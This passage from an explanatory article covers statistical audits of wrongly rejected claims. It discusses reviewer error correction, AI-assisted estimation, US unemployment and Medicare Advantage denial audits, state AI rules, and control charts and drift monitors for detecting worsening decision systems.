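| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 23.1% |
| 80% | 98% | 17.2% |
| 50% | 98% | 27.9% |
| 60% | 95% | 18.9% |
| 60% | 100% | 25.7% |

The insurer can measure its reviewers' error rates by comparing their labels with full investigations of a random subset. Suppose investigators look into 100 of the 400 cases and find 23 wrong rejections, 14 of which the reviewers had caught. The estimated sensitivity is 61%, but with so few cases the range is roughly 41% to 81%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 17% to 34%, even if specificity is exactly 98%.

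The correction also widens the margin of error. A reported share of 15.4% from 400 cases has a margin of 3.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.58 (sensitivity + specificity − 1) raises it to 6.1. The margin would be 4.1 points if reviewers never made mistakes. As this divisor approaches zero, the reviewers are close to guessing and the corrected figure becomes useless.

Reviewers' error rates measured on one version of the system may not hold for later versions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate.

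A claims audit could make the same mistake after retraining. Suppose the true share of wrong rejections rises to 30% with the new version, but the errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 40% of them. The reviewers will report 13.4%. Correcting that figure with their error rates from the old version gives 19.7%, so the new version looks better than the old one, which had 23.1%. The insurer therefore needs a new set of full investigations for each version.

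### Using an AI reviewer on many cases

A language model could re-read all 11,700 rejected files in the time that people need for a few hundred. It will make mistakes, so the insurer can't treat its verdicts as labels. But if investigators also check a random sample, they can measure how far off the AI reviewer is on average and subtract the error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With each label recorded as 1 for a wrong rejection and 0 for a correct one, the estimate is

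AI reviewer's share for all cases − average of (AI label − human label) in the human-checked sample

Suppose the AI reviewer judges that 19% of all the rejections were wrong, and investigators check 400 of the cases without seeing its answers.

| | Investigators: wrong rejection | Investigators: correct rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer: wrong rejection | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| AI reviewer: correct rejection | 28 | 300 | 328 |
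| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

In the sample, the AI reviewer finds a share of 18% and the investigators find 23%, so the reviewer's figure is 5 points too low. The corrected estimate is 19% + 5 = 24%, with a margin of about 3.0 points. The investigators' labels alone would give a margin of 4.1 points, and the investigators would have to check more than 750 cases to reduce it to 3.0. If audit probabilities varied, analysts would weight each difference by one divided by the case's audit probability, as before.

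A refinement called PPI++ decides from the data how much to rely on the AI reviewer:

human share + *λ* × (AI share for all cases − AI share in the sample)

The weight *λ* (lambda) is close to 1 if the AI reviewer is accurate and close to 0 if it adds nothing. With *λ* = 1, the formula gives the same 24%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on about 1,400 cases in which people had chosen the better of two chatbots' answers. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, also picked a winner in each case. The researchers used the human choices for a random 10% of the cases and estimated how often people preferred one chatbot, repeating this 1,000 times with a new random split. Each method produced a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time.

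| Method | How often the range was right | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | Varied widely, down to 0% | Not reported |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 100% | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 points |

The AI judges' uncorrected verdicts sometimes gave narrow ranges that missed the truth in every split. The Rogan–Gladen ranges always contained the truth but were too wide to be useful, because the formula divides by a number that is small when the judges are weak. PPI++ did best, but its advantage is smaller than it looks. Each chatbot pair had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give a range about 25 points wide. With judges this poor, the insurer would do as well using only the human labels.

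When there are very few human labels, prediction-powered inference can do worse than using those labels alone, according to evidence cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The paper's software requires at least 15 labels, but even 15 is too few for wrong rejections, since a typical sample of that size would contain only three or four of them.

### Errors that the reviewer and the system share

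An AI reviewer may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to find. If the insurer uses one language model both to decide claims and to review them, the model may misread a clause the same way both times and approve every resulting rejection. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because different language models often make highly correlated errors (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, 2026).

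Prediction-powered inference still gives an unbiased estimate in this situation, as long as the human labels are right. In the extreme case, the AI reviewer finds no wrong rejections and the investigators find 23% in their sample. The estimate is then 0% + 23 = 23%, with the same 4.1-point margin as the human sample alone, so the AI reviewer has saved no work but hasn't biased the result. This protection disappears if people check only the cases that the AI reviewer flags, because the shared errors are among the cases it passes. It also disappears if the AI reviewer can change the human labels. In Pinterest's system, the AI model that writes explanations for training data cannot overwrite a human reviewer's label.

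No formula can correct an error that the investigators share with the system and the AI reviewer. If the insurer's written guidance wrongly excludes physiotherapy after surgery, the system may have learned that exclusion from past decisions, the AI reviewer's instructions may repeat it, and the investigators may have applied it for years. Every comparison among the three would then show close agreement. To find such errors, the insurer can send some of the sampled claims to an outside doctor or lawyer who works from the policy itself and never sees the company's guidance.

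## What audits of real rejected claims have found

Audits of American unemployment insurance provide a long public record of random checks on rejected claims. The U.S. Department of Labor completed a five-state pilot of checks on denials in 1987 and ran a second pilot in 1997–98. The national programme, Denied Claims Accuracy, began in August 2001 and is still running. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the states' deadlines for finishing the 2025 cases.

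Each year, each state samples about 150 denials of each of three types. The first type is based on a finding that the worker earned or worked too little to qualify. The second is based on how the job ended, since people who quit without good cause or lose their job for misconduct usually get nothing. The third is based on the other requirements for staying eligible, such as looking for work, being available for it and reporting income. Investigators contact the claimant, the employer and anyone else with relevant facts, such as a doctor or a union, and then decide whether the denial was right.

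U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B* gives national results for the year to June 2023.

| Reason for denial | Denials | Cases investigated | Wrong denials | Wrong and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.3% ± 0.8 | 9.6% |
| How the job ended | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.1% ± 0.7 | 9.4% |
| Other conditions | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.9% ± 0.7 | 10.8% |

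Together these rates imply about 743,000 wrong denials out of 6.1 million, or 12.1%. That is a count of decisions, and one worker can receive several.

The last column shows how well ordinary corrections work. By the time investigators finished a case, the agency or an appeal had corrected only about one wrong denial in six. Some claimants will have won appeals later, because states are supposed to finish 85% of these investigations within 90 days, but most of the errors were still uncorrected months after the decision. The audit itself directly corrects very few wrong denials, since investigators examined only 0.4% of all denials.

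*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, reports that the share of denials that were wrong ranged from 9% to 19% over ten years. The error rate for denials over past earnings varied most in recent years, from 17.7% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2022. There is no national figure for 2021 because only seven states sampled denials during the pandemic. For denials over how a job ended, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) reports a slow rise in the error rate, from 7.6% in 2002 to 12.4% in 2022. The department says unclear forms and letters are among the things that contribute to wrong denials in general.

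### How many of these people were owed money

A denial can be wrong without costing the claimant anything. Investigators count it as wrong if the stated reason doesn't hold up, even if the worker was ineligible on some other ground. O’Rourke breaks the wrong denials down by what happened next, and the national figures work out roughly as follows:

- In 51% of them, the state paid the claimant.
- In 34%, no payment was due, because the claimant was ineligible for another reason or had not claimed the week in question.
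- In 16%, the state could not act, for example because its rules made the decision final.

If we count only the first group, about 6% of all denials led to a payment, half the headline rate. But some people in the other two groups also lost money because of the wrong denial. A worker whose claim the state has refused outright may not realise they must keep filing a weekly form while they appeal. If they stop filing and then win, the state owes them nothing for the weeks they didn't claim. The figures for Georgia imply that the state could do nothing about three quarters of its wrong denials over past earnings.

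An insurer that runs a similar audit should therefore publish at least two figures, one for wrong decisions and one for claimants who should have been paid. It should also check whether its own deadlines are preventing payment.

The Department of Labor doesn't estimate the money lost to wrong denials. O'Rourke cites a study of the second pilot that put the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits paid. That estimate is more than 25 years old.

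### From an error rate to a cause

Investigators record the history of each case, so analysts can split the sample and look for groups with unusually many errors. This helps an agency see what to fix, which it can't learn from the national rate of 11% alone. The clearest example is denials over past earnings.

A state normally decides whether someone has earned enough by adding up their wages in the first four of the last five completed quarters. For a worker who claims in August 2026, that period runs from April 2025 to March 2026. If the worker started their job in January 2026, only three months of wages count. Most states therefore have an alternative period, typically the last four completed quarters, which would add this worker's wages from April to June. Some states also accept wages from before the normal period.

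O'Rourke reports how often denials were wrong in 2023, broken down by whether the agency had recalculated the claimant's entitlement before the audit and whether it had used one of these other periods.

| What the agency had done | Estimated denials | Share wrong | Estimated wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalculation | 965,559 | 6% | 60,000 |
| Recalculated, using another period | 358,804 | 12% | 43,100 |
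| Recalculated, without using another period | 103,193 | 56% | 57,800 |

The last group contains 7% of the denials but 36% of the wrong ones. Its estimate comes from 582 sampled cases and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 56% and 6%.

The agencies' failure to use the alternative period may have caused some of the errors. According to the Department of Labor, as quoted by O'Rourke, only 39% of the claimants denied over earnings in states with an alternative period got a decision about whether they qualified under it. But agencies probably recalculate harder cases more often, such as those with missing wage records, and O'Rourke suggests that this explains some of the difference.

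An agency may also have recalculated some of these claims because it had already noticed its mistake. But agencies and appeals had corrected only about 24,000 wrong denials over earnings by the time the investigations ended. Even if all of those were in the last group, about a third of that group's denials would still have been wrong and uncorrected.

An agency can use the sample to decide where to look first. Re-examining 1,000 old denials would uncover about 560 errors if they all came from the last group, and about 60 if they all came from the first. Someone still has to read the files to establish the cause.

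### Errors that staff could not have seen

Investigators also record what the agency had done about the problem before they arrived. The table shows the national figures O'Rourke gives, as shares of the wrong denials of each type. It omits a few rare categories.

| Before the audit | Past earnings | How the job ended | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed procedure and could not have detected the error | 45% | 21% | 38% |
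| Staff identified the issue but took the wrong action | 11% | 50% | 33% |
| Staff identified the issue but did not resolve it | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Staff missed it because they did not follow procedure | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Agency had already resolved it | 13% | 2% | 10% |

Half of the wrong denials over how a job ended happened because staff spotted the issue but handled it badly. Better training, of staff or a model, might prevent many of those. But across all three types, staff could not have detected over a third of the errors even by doing everything correctly. Usually someone else had supplied wrong or incomplete facts, so a better model working from the same files would make the same mistakes.

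### State results

The national figures average over states with quite different problems. These are the shares of wrong denials in five of them, from the same Department of Labor filing:

| State | Past earnings | How the job ended | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 25.6% ± 7.8 | 23.1% ± 7.6 | 36.4% ± 9.0 |
| Connecticut | 51.1% ± 9.9 | 8.7% ± 4.1 | 18.1% ± 6.2 |
| Georgia | 34.8% ± 8.6 | 2.3% ± 2.7 | 0.7% ± 1.4 |
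| Texas | 4.7% ± 3.3 | 5.3% ± 3.7 | 5.6% ± 3.9 |
| Delaware | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

Georgia's results support sampling each type of denial separately. About a third of its denials over earnings were wrong. Because those denials are a small part of its caseload, its overall share of wrong denials was only about 4.6%, well below the national 12.1%. A single overall sample would have made Georgia look like one of the better states.

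Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's earnings denials. Audits of paid claims also found that the recorded wages were right in only half of Georgia's cases, compared with more than 85% nationally. When Georgia's records understated a worker's wages, the average shortfall was $6,022. A new decision system would do little for these workers unless the state also got better wage records from employers.

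California had about 10% of the country's denials and, by these estimates, 24% of the wrong ones. Its error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Investigators found some error in 97% of California's denials over earnings, but only 26% were wrong denials. In most of the others, staff had mishandled the alternative period for a worker who would not have qualified anyway. Those workers may still have grounds to complain about the procedure. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which O'Rourke cites, estimated that wrong denials leave between $500 million and $1 billion in benefits unpaid in the state each year.

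Delaware's perfect score, which would put it first in a ranking of states by published rate, is very weak evidence that its denials were correct. The state drew 155 denials of each type but had finished only seven to nine investigations of each when the department compiled the results. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero here, for the reason explained earlier, but with nine cases and no errors, the true share of wrong denials could be as high as 28%. The unfinished cases may also have been the difficult ones.

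### What the investigators can miss

Investigators often don't hear from the person whose claim they are checking. In the 2024 audits, they did not interview the claimant in 56% of rejections over earnings, 50% of rejections over how a job ended and 41% of other rejections, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. For paid claims, the figure was 19%. People who were refused benefits have less reason to reply, and some have found work or moved away.

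The department argues that the missing interviews don't bias the results much, because investigators can get the facts from employers, agency records and other people. Investigators completed 98% of the denied cases. An employer's payroll is probably enough to settle a dispute about wages, but the department's argument is less convincing when the dispute is about why someone left a job. If a worker quit because a supervisor harassed them, and only the employer answers the investigator's call, the file may support the denial. The error rates for this type of denial are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though nobody can say by how much.

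Some evidence suggests that claimants who don't respond have different cases from those who do. Among paid claims in the 2023 audits, investigators found errors in 25% of cases where the claimant didn't respond and 14% where they did. But this comparison can't be applied to denials, because claimants who ignore the questionnaire can lose eligibility for that reason alone, which would inflate the 25% figure, and because errors in paid claims usually favor the claimant, unlike wrongful denials.

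How investigators gather facts also affects how much error they find. In 1991 the department compared telephone and in-person interviews in four states. In one state the two methods found almost the same rate of overpayment. In the other three, investigators using the telephone found only 60% as much, at about half the cost. Investigators now interview fewer than 1 in 200 denied claimants in person. The experiment covered overpayments, so it doesn't give a correction factor for wrong denials. But it is a reason to treat the published rates as the results of a moderately thorough check.

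The programme also has limits that come from its rules:

- Investigators examine only the type of issue behind the denial. If a state refused a worker for quitting, they don't check whether the worker had earned enough, so some people in the "wrong" column may have been ineligible on grounds that nobody investigated.
- For denials over earnings, the state waits two weeks before it draws the sample, so that wages from other states or federal jobs can arrive. A worker whom the state refused and then accepted within that time doesn't appear in the results.
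- The investigators work for the state and judge each case by the state's law and written policies. If a written policy misreads the law, they may share the mistake.

### Denials by software and by people

The audits cover formal denials whether a person or a program made them, and the form that investigators fill in for an earnings denial does not record which, so none of these rates measures the accuracy of AI. A state that had automated half of its decisions could not use the published figures to compare those decisions with the rest.

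That is a pity, because states have automated a good deal, sometimes disastrously. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused workers of fraud and had a 93% error rate in its first two years. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement. O'Rourke also cites research by the Century Foundation, which found that denial rates rose across the country in states that modernised their technology. Nobody has established whether the new systems caught more ineligible claims or turned away more people who were entitled to benefits.

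Young and colleagues, in a study O'Rourke cites, used data from the unemployment audits and found that agencies make more errors when the eligibility rules are more complex, and that automation did not reduce this effect. They studied older kinds of automation, and a modern language model may handle complicated rules better. States could find out by adding one field to the form to record which system and version made each decision.

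### One week of Medicare Advantage denials

In April 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published the best-known random check of denials in American health insurance. It covered Medicare Advantage, the private plans described earlier. The inspector general's staff drew a stratified random sample from the denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample contained 250 refused requests for prior authorisation and 250 refused requests for payment. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records in cases that needed clinical judgement.

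The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. Of the refused payments, 18% met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules. The margins of error, calculated by the usual formula, are roughly 4 and 5 percentage points respectively.

The reviewers found that some insurers had denied requests by applying clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. Others said a request lacked documents when the reviewers thought the file already had enough to justify the care. The wrong payment refusals often happened because staff overlooked something in a manual review or because the insurer had set up or updated its claims software incorrectly. As with unemployment, the results mix human and automated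 errors, and they predate today's language models.

The 2024 appeal data showed only that between 9% and 98% of authorisation denials were wrong. The inspector general's random sample of 250 cases put the share at about 9–17% for the week it covered. The two years aren't strictly comparable, but no amount of appeal data would have produced an estimate that precise.

The agency that runs Medicare accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations, which were to issue clearer guidance on the insurers' own clinical criteria, cover the problem in its audits of insurers, and direct insurers to find the sources of their manual and software errors. The inspector general did not recommend regularly sampling denials at random and publishing the error rate. The data came from a single week in 2019, so they can't show whether the changes worked.

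The inspector general published two more reports on the subject on 11 June 2026. Ferrarin (2026), in *HHS OIG Reports 'Concerning' Medicare Advantage Denials*, names UnitedHealth Group, Humana and CVS Health among the insurers concerned. A month later, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that gaps in the reporting requirements still obscure the extent of denials. The committee also accused Medicare Advantage insurers of abusing prior authorisation, a charge that a denial rate alone cannot support.

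### Published denial rates

Under a federal rule from 2024, certain insurers must now publish how many prior-authorisation requests they deny, how long they take to decide and how often appeals succeed. The first reports, covering 2025, were due in March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses them. According to the summary of the results in Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*, insurers denied between 12% and 18% of standard requests across Medicare Advantage, marketplace plans and privately run Medicaid plans. Insurers don't have to include the reasons for denials in these reports or separate the figures by type of service.

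An insurer with a lower denial rate can still wrongly deny a larger share of requests, so it is a mistake to read such a ranking as a ranking by accuracy. Suppose one insurer denies 12% of requests and 20% of those denials are wrong, while another denies 18% and 10% of those denials are wrong. The first wrongly denies 2.4% of all requests and the second 1.8%. The published figures include denial rates, but finding the error rates requires rechecking the denials.

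### UnitedHealth's review of its policies

UnitedHealth Group has responded to criticism by paying outside firms to examine its business. The first results, from FTI Consulting and Analysis Group, came out in December 2025. The firms called the company's policies "robust" but also pointed to ongoing problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025).

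The November 2026 review covered UnitedHealthcare's medical policies. The company again hired FTI Consulting, along with Rubrum Advising, a physician-led firm that specialises in coverage policy. The reviewers compared how UnitedHealthcare develops, maintains and oversees its policies with external standards. UnitedHealth Group's *Our Commitment to Strong Performance and Progress* (2026) reports that they found "an industry-leading approach" with a highly qualified team and rigorous processes.

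UnitedHealth Group's case for the reviews is reasonable but limited. The company says that medical policies inform coverage decisions and help patients get the right care, and that it wants to be open about what the reviews find. Bad policies would produce bad denials. The inspector general's review found such denials from 2019, in which insurers refused care based on criteria that Medicare doesn't use.

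The review did not cover how UnitedHealthcare applies its policies to patients, so the share of its rejections that were wrong is unknown. Even if its rules on past earnings had been flawless, Georgia would have wrongly refused many workers because it had the wrong wages for them.

The company could settle the question at modest cost by having the same firms draw a few hundred of its denials at random, investigate them and publish the share that were wrong, with a margin of error. The inspector general did this for 15 insurers with 500 cases.

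### Medicare's own AI pilot

Traditional Medicare, which has required prior approval for few services, began using AI in the approval process in January 2026. Its pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators.

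The payment terms have drawn the most criticism. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures, so a company can earn more by refusing more requests. Medicare responds that a licensed clinician must make every recommendation not to pay, and that a doctor can resubmit a refused request.

Both safeguards are useful, but neither measures how many refusals are wrong. A clinician who sees the software's decision first may defer to it, and when a doctor gives up after a refusal, no label records whether the refusal was correct. To judge the pilot's accuracy, Medicare would need a blind review of a random sample of refused and approved requests.

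The pilot's design makes such a sample more important than usual. If a company's refusals save money, the spending figures don't show how much of the saving came from stopping unnecessary care, as Medicare intended, and how much, if any, came from patients going without necessary care.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate AI in claim denials, mostly by requiring a person to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has allowed only physicians and other qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and insurers there must let regulators inspect their AI tools. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually. Texas prohibits insurers and firms that review care from letting an automated system make a denial, even in part. Its insurance commissioner may audit their use of such systems at any time.

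Maryland comes a little closer to the audit cycle by requiring insurers to review the performance and outcomes of their AI tools at least every quarter and revise the tools where necessary. California also requires periodic assessment. However, an insurer might satisfy either law by studying its appeals or processing times, which would not reveal the rejections that nobody contests.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage similarly allow insurers to use an algorithm to assist with a decision but require them to consider the individual patient's circumstances. Before an insurer denies coverage on medical grounds, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. Since 2024 the rules have also limited when insurers can apply their own clinical criteria in place of Medicare's.

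None of these rules requires a random sample of denials, though a regulator with the power to inspect could choose to draw one. Requiring a human decision may prevent some errors, and it gives the patient somebody to hold responsible. But the unemployment figures come largely from systems in which people made or supervised the decisions, and about one denial in eight was still wrong.

The older law on unemployment benefits is stricter in this respect. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* notes that a federal regulation requires state agencies to conduct the accuracy investigations, which include the samples of denials. The requirement applies whatever technology a state uses, so it would cover an AI system without a change in the law.

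### Which errors cost an agency money

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly food stamps, also has random checks of both approvals and rejections. For quality control, the states that run it must sample households that receive benefits and households whose benefits they denied, ended or suspended. Reviewers check whether each negative decision was right and whether the state followed the correct procedure, including the notice it sent. The case and procedural error rate combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show what share of rejections were wrong. As in California's unemployment audits, a faulty letter can count as an error even if the household was ineligible.

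The financial penalties depend only on the first sample. A state that pays households too much or too little too often can owe the federal government money. Under a law passed in 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more are also due to start paying between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. That rate includes underpayments but not benefits that the state wrongly refused.

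Unemployment insurance has a milder version of the same imbalance. Federal law requires the Department of Labor to report an improper payment rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. For the year to June 2023, the rate was 14.9%, nearly all of it overpayment. It excludes the estimated 743,000 wrong denials because a denied claim has no payment to measure.

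Under rules like these, an agency can lower its official error rate by asking for more proof in every doubtful case. Suppose a state has 1,000 doubtful food-benefit applications, of which 600 are valid. If it accepts them all, the 400 invalid ones count as payment errors. If it refuses them all, none of them adds to the payment error rate, but 600 eligible households go without benefits. Those refusals would show up in the second sample, but the state would pay no penalty for them.

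## Reading the results over time and deciding when to act

An insurer that audits its system every week will see the estimated share of wrong rejections go up and down even if the system never changes. Suppose the system rejects 3,000 claims a week and reviewers check a random 150 of them. Over the past year, 10% of the rejections were wrong, or about 15 in each sample. This week the reviewers find 21, which is 14%. If 10% of all rejections were still wrong, reviewers would find 21 or more errors about one week in 14, so this result is weak evidence that anything has changed.

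Much of the movement on real dashboards occurs without any change in the link between a model's scores and the outcomes it predicts. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied a model that predicts which American borrowers will repay their mortgages early. Xu calculated how much the model's area under the curve would have varied from month to month if the link between its scores and early repayment had stayed fixed, and got 78% of the observed variance in 2004–2015 and 70% in 2016–2025. The ranges around these estimates are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but someone who investigated every dip would usually have found nothing wrong with the model.

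### Control charts

A control chart plots each week's result against a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. The usual limit is three standard errors above the normal level. With 150 cases and a normal share of 10%, the standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 150) = 2.45 percentage points

so the limit is 10% + 7.35 points, or about 17%. In practice, 27 or more errors in a week set off the alarm. If the true share stays at 10%, this happens about once in ten years.

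A limit that gives so few false alarms is also slow to detect a real increase. If the true share rises to 15%, the system wrongly rejects an extra 150 people a week, but each week has only an 18% chance of crossing the limit. The alarm therefore takes 5.6 weeks on average, and by then the system has wrongly rejected about 840 extra people. There is a 14% chance that ten weeks pass without an alarm.

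Larger samples help because they bring the limit closer to the normal level.

| Rejections audited each week | Limit | Chance of an alarm each week if the true share is 15% | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 17.3% | 18% | 5.6 weeks |
| 300 | 15.2% | 46% | 2.2 weeks |
| 600 | 13.7% | 80% | 1.2 weeks |

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart raises an alarm sooner from the same 150 reviews by adding up small excesses from week to week. Each week the analyst adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts 18, which is between the 15 errors normally expected and the 22.5 expected at an error share of 15%. The analyst resets the total to zero if it falls below zero and raises the alarm if it reaches 13.

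Suppose reviewers find 21, 24, 20 and 26 errors in four successive weeks. None of these counts reaches 27, so the ordinary chart gives no alarm. The CUSUM's running total goes 3, 9, 11, 19, and it raises an alarm in the fourth week. If the error rate rises to 15%, the CUSUM takes about three and a half weeks on average to detect it, and its false alarms are still more than ten years apart. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) notes that for a given average time between false alarms, the CUSUM has the shortest or nearly the shortest average delay.

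Choosing the alarm level still involves a trade-off, since a higher level gives fewer false alarms but detects fewer shifts. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of medical risk models, ran 48 simulations in which performance shifted partway through. At the lowest alarm level tested, the CUSUM detected 41 of the shifts, and 11 runs had at least one false alarm. Doubling the level cut the runs with false alarms to 3 and the detections to 38.

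Both charts detect only changes, so a system that has wrongly rejected one claimant in ten since its first day will never set them off. The wrong-rejection share can also rise because fewer invalid claims are coming in, as the worked example showed, so analysts should plot the estimated valid-claim rejection rate beside that share.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Without a chart, an analyst might calculate an ordinary 95% interval from each week's sample and raise an alarm whenever the interval excludes 10%. If the system hasn't changed, this produces a false alarm in about 5% of weeks. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

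Pooling all the results so far and recalculating the interval each week is better but doesn't solve the problem. After 50 checks, the chance that at least one interval has excluded the true share is about 32%, and it keeps growing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. If an analyst checks every week and stops at the first alarming result, the sample size depends on the results.

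A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each new result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) credits the idea to Darling and Robbins, who published it in 1967.

Betting gives the simplest explanation of how it works. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that more than 10% of rejections are wrong. Each wrong rejection in the audit multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.944. If the true share is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

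0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1

so the bets are fair. A result known as Ville's inequality limits how lucky a gambler can get: the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 with fair bets is at most 1 in 20. The insurer can check the gambler's money after every case for as long as it likes and raise the alarm at $20, and the risk of a false alarm will never exceed 5% in total. To build the full sequence, the analyst runs a similar bet against every possible share and keeps the shares whose gamblers haven't yet reached $20.

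This protection makes the intervals wider. After ten weeks, or 1,500 cases, the ordinary margin around 10% is 1.5 points, while a common type of confidence sequence has a margin of about 2.4 points even if the analyst tuned it for that week. The method is also slow to detect a late change. After 40 normal weeks the gambler is almost broke, and five weeks at 15% would raise the average share since the start to only 10.6%. The CUSUM is nearly the same bet, with the gambler's money topped up to $1 whenever it falls below that. It detects a late change faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

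An insurer can use the CUSUM to check whether the system has recently got worse, and the confidence sequence to check whether its average error since release is above an agreed limit. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that raises an alarm when the lower end of the sequence for live errors exceeds the upper end of the range from validation by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance prevents a very large audit from raising the alarm over a trivial increase.

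### Signals that need no labels

Reviewers may take weeks to label a sample, but a computer can compare today's claims with last year's overnight. It can track the inputs (such as claimants' ages or the length of documents) and the model's scores and rejection rate. If a software update blanks a field on every form, these checks can show the problem the same day.

Statistical comparisons often detect changes faster than error checks do. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that, in tests on supply-chain forecasts, the comparisons took 6 days to detect a change, while a monitor of forecast errors took 12. But the comparisons also gave more false alarms.

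The number of false alarms depends on the method and on how much data it gets. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that had not changed. The population stability index, which lenders commonly use, sorts cases into bands (ten in this test) and measures how far the share in each band has moved. With 50 cases a day it raised a false alarm on all 30 days, and with 200 a day on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on less than one day in the 30 at every sample size. It also detected a large shift in people's ages on up to 90% of the days after the shift began, while a third method detected it on almost none. Singh measured only whether the methods detected the shift, and a change in claimants' ages may not harm a claims system.

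In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on data where a model's performance had dropped. With 50 unlabelled cases, the methods detected the drop between 4% and 99% of the time. One method, which trains a classifier to tell new data from old, caught 98% of the failures on heart-disease records from different hospitals but 4% on a set of photographs. An insurer couldn't know beforehand how well a method would work on its own claims.

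Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan trained a second model to recognise cases that the first would probably get wrong, then tested it on census data from other states and years. It caught 48% of the harmful changes, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On that evidence, an alarm from such a monitor deserves prompt attention, but the lack of one is weak evidence that no harmful change has occurred.

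Some errors don't show up in these signals, however good the method. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) used a model trained on 2008 data to follow 1.37 million LendingClub loans. The combined warning score reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there only because borrowers and lending standards had changed. When Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans and changed nothing else, none of the four monitors responded, because they don't use outcomes. They would miss the change in cover for hearing tests, described earlier, for the same reason.

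*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of how organisations monitor their models, found only two sources that tracked changes in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with labels to cover this gap. The labels have to arrive quickly. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and the inputs gave no reliable signal of the decline. A monitor with immediate labels detected the decline soon after it began, but with labels a year late, it did not detect it within the simulated period.

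Label-free signals are best used to decide where to audit next. If the rejection rate for dental claims jumps on Tuesday, the insurer can raise the audit probability for dental rejections on Wednesday. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran CUSUM charts on the findings of chest X-ray software, adjusted for patients' age and sex so that an influx of older patients would be less likely to look like a software fault. An insurer could adjust its rejection rate for the type of claim in the same way. The study tested feasibility, not accuracy, and several of its authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

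### From an alarm to a cause

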